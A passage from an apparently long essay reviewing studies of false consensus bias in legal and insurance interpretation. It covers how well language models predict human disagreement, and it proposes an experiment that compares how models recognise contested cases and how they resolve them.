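| Earth movement: can't decide | 20% | 37% | 6% | 79% |

The judges expected about 70% or more of their colleagues to agree with them, whichever answer they gave. Judges in the majority were therefore nearly right, but only because they happened to be in the majority. Some groups were very small (only four judges thought pollution had caused the disease), but the average overestimate was statistically significant in both scenarios.

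The undecided judges had noticed that the pollution question was hard, but they did not predict the disagreement over it. They expected 77% of judges to be undecided too, when most had given a firm answer.

Self-interest doesn't seem to explain these results. For half the laypeople, a "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer didn't, but this made no significant difference. Warning people about the bias may not help, since people in an earlier experiment described by Solan and colleagues still showed it after being told about it.

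Solan and colleagues used only two contested scenarios, so they couldn't show whether people expect less agreement on contested cases than on clear ones. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, came closer to showing this. They wrote 46 sets of insurance claims. Each set kept the policy wording the same and varied the facts, so that one claim was clearly covered, one was clearly not covered, and one was controversial. In one set, the policy covers damage "from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". The wind damages a roof directly in the covered claim and drives waves from a lake into the house in the controversial one.

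In one study, 1,380 Americans each judged three claims from different sets. On the controversial claims, they overestimated how many people agreed with their own answer by 15 percentage points on average. They had only a weak sense of which answers were common. Across all the claims, the agreement they expected rose by about 2 points for every 10-point rise in actual agreement.

Waldon and colleagues made similar mistakes when they designed the test. They had expected nearly everyone to reject the "not covered" claims, but only 72% of answers rejected them. For some sets, such as two about identity theft, people gave much the same answers to all three versions. The researchers acknowledge that they probably showed some false consensus bias themselves. Respondents may also have favoured the customer, which would explain some of the unexpected answers.

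### Asking about other readers

Whether people recognise an unclear case can depend on how the question is worded. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, point out that calling a statute ambiguous may mean that the reader is unsure about it, or that readers would disagree about it, however sure each of them is. When they asked nearly 1,000 law students simply whether statutes were ambiguous, students with strong views about who should win were much less likely to say yes. Answers depended far less on those views when the question was whether ordinary readers would find the statute ambiguous.

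Asking whether both readings are plausible is not a safe alternative, because the answer also depends on the reader's own preferences, according to a passage quoted in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010). A reader who wants one side to win will tend to find the other side's argument weak, so the existence of two good arguments may not be enough to show that reader that a case is contested.

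The same three researchers extended the work to resolving cases in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), with more than 1,500 law students. The students said who should win as a matter of policy, then had to set that preference aside and choose between two readings of the statute. Some chose the reading they thought fitted the text best, some the one the drafters intended, and others the one ordinary readers would choose.

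One case concerned whether a law against knowingly distributing sexual images of minors required a seller to know that the person shown was a minor. Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought the government's reading fitted the text better, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When the question was about ordinary readers, the figures were 37% and 40%.

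Across the study's four cases, each one-point increase in students' preference for the government went with a 0.53-point shift in its favour in their own readings of the statute, both on four-point scales. The shift was 0.48 points for their judgments of the drafters' intent and 0.21 for their judgments of how ordinary readers would interpret the statute. Their predictions of what a court would decide also followed their preferences. Drafters and courts have authority over a statute, so preferences were more closely tied to students' attempts to resolve a case as the rule's owner would than to their attempts to predict ordinary readers. Part of the correlation may arise because students' readings of a statute shaped their views of who should win.

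An answer that is free of preference can still be wrong. Farnsworth and colleagues did not compare the students' predictions with ordinary readers' actual views, and ordinary readers do not decide what the law is. In one case, the question was whether a man who had offered a gun in exchange for cocaine had "used" a firearm. Most of the students thought ordinary readers would side with him, but the Supreme Court had sided with the government by six votes to three.

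These results seem to conflict with those of Solan and colleagues, whose participants also had to think about other people and did it badly. The order of the questions may explain the difference. Solan and colleagues asked participants for their own answer first, then how many people would share it. The students whom Farnsworth and colleagues asked about ordinary readers had not given a reading of their own. If that is the reason, a developer should ask a model to predict reviewers' votes before it gives a verdict, or in a separate conversation.

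Students may also be a poor guide to professionals. Temple Law's page on law professor David A Hoffman's research describes another experiment, which gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The students' and the public's answers varied with their cultural values, but the judges' and lawyers' did not. Legal training may therefore protect against this kind of bias, though it did not keep the judges in Solan and colleagues' study from overestimating agreement.

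### Models at both tasks

Waldon and colleagues also asked a model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to predict how many of 100 English speakers would think each claim was covered. Without examples, it answered "ninety" or "eighty" 98% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers. With nine worked examples, they accounted for 33%. In one claim, a storm caused a power cut, and the customer then dropped a candle and burned his roof. Only 3% of people thought his storm damage cover applied, but even with examples the model's most frequent prediction was 90%.

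That model is several generations old, but the later models in Ni and colleagues' tests also had limited success at predicting disagreement. Dong and colleagues got moderately good results from a simulated panel, but they tested only whether it recognised unclear cases, not whether its verdicts were right.

Afane and colleagues' questions about unemployment benefits come closest to comparing the two tasks. With basic instructions, GPT-5.2 did far better on complete cases than on incomplete ones, but improved instructions reversed this by making it more willing to withhold a verdict. Comparing pairs of cases would avoid this effect, because a model that became equally cautious about every case would still rank them in the same order. The incomplete cases were unclear because facts were missing, so they don't show whether models can recognise a contested rule.

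### Two answers

A contested case is easier to recognise than to resolve if the system has evidence of how other people read the rule. Moderators kept reversing each other's decisions on the Arabic post, so a clerk who had never seen Meta's policy on slurs could tell that the case was contested. But she couldn't tell from a count of past votes which verdict Meta's policy team would accept.

Without such evidence, readers must predict disagreement from their own understanding of the rule, and the advantage may disappear. The judges in Solan and colleagues' study expected broad agreement even when few of their colleagues shared their answer. Models are often overconfident too. The best possible performance on evenly divided cases is still higher for recognition than for resolution, but nobody has shown that models come closer to the maximum in recognition than in resolution.

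Indeterminate cases are harder to recognise than to resolve. If the rule leaves both answers open, the council may accept either verdict on the skateboard, in which case a coin toss would resolve the matter. Showing that the case is indeterminate requires showing that nothing in the rule, its purpose or the accepted methods of interpretation favours one answer. Developers also can't train or test a detector for indeterminate cases, because they have no agreed set of labelled examples.

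### An experiment on both tasks

None of these studies scored the same models on both tasks using matched clear and contested cases. Waldon and colleagues' design is a good starting point for such a study, because it keeps the clause fixed and changes only the facts. About 30 trained reviewers should judge each case independently, and their votes, not the researchers' own guesses, should decide whether it is labelled clear or contested.

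The rule owner would then rule on every case without seeing the votes. Later, the owner should rule again on a sample of the cases. If the owner reverses 30% of its rulings on the contested cases, a model that disagrees with its first rulings on those cases at the same rate may be doing as well as anyone could.

Each model would get the same file in two separate conversations. In one, it would estimate the probability that the owner permits the case. In the other, it would predict how many of the 30 reviewers would vote each way. Scoring both tasks on pairs of cases would make their scores comparable. With 200 clear and 200 contested cases, a recognition score of around 75% would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. The reviewers would need to make 12,000 judgements in total.

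The clear cases should include some that are difficult for a model, for example because the verdict depends on an obscure definition in the reviewers' guidance. Otherwise a model could score well on recognition just by being unsure whenever a case is hard for it. Some reviewers should also do both tasks, predicting their colleagues' votes on cases they haven't judged themselves. This would show whether a model recognises contested cases better than the people who would receive them.
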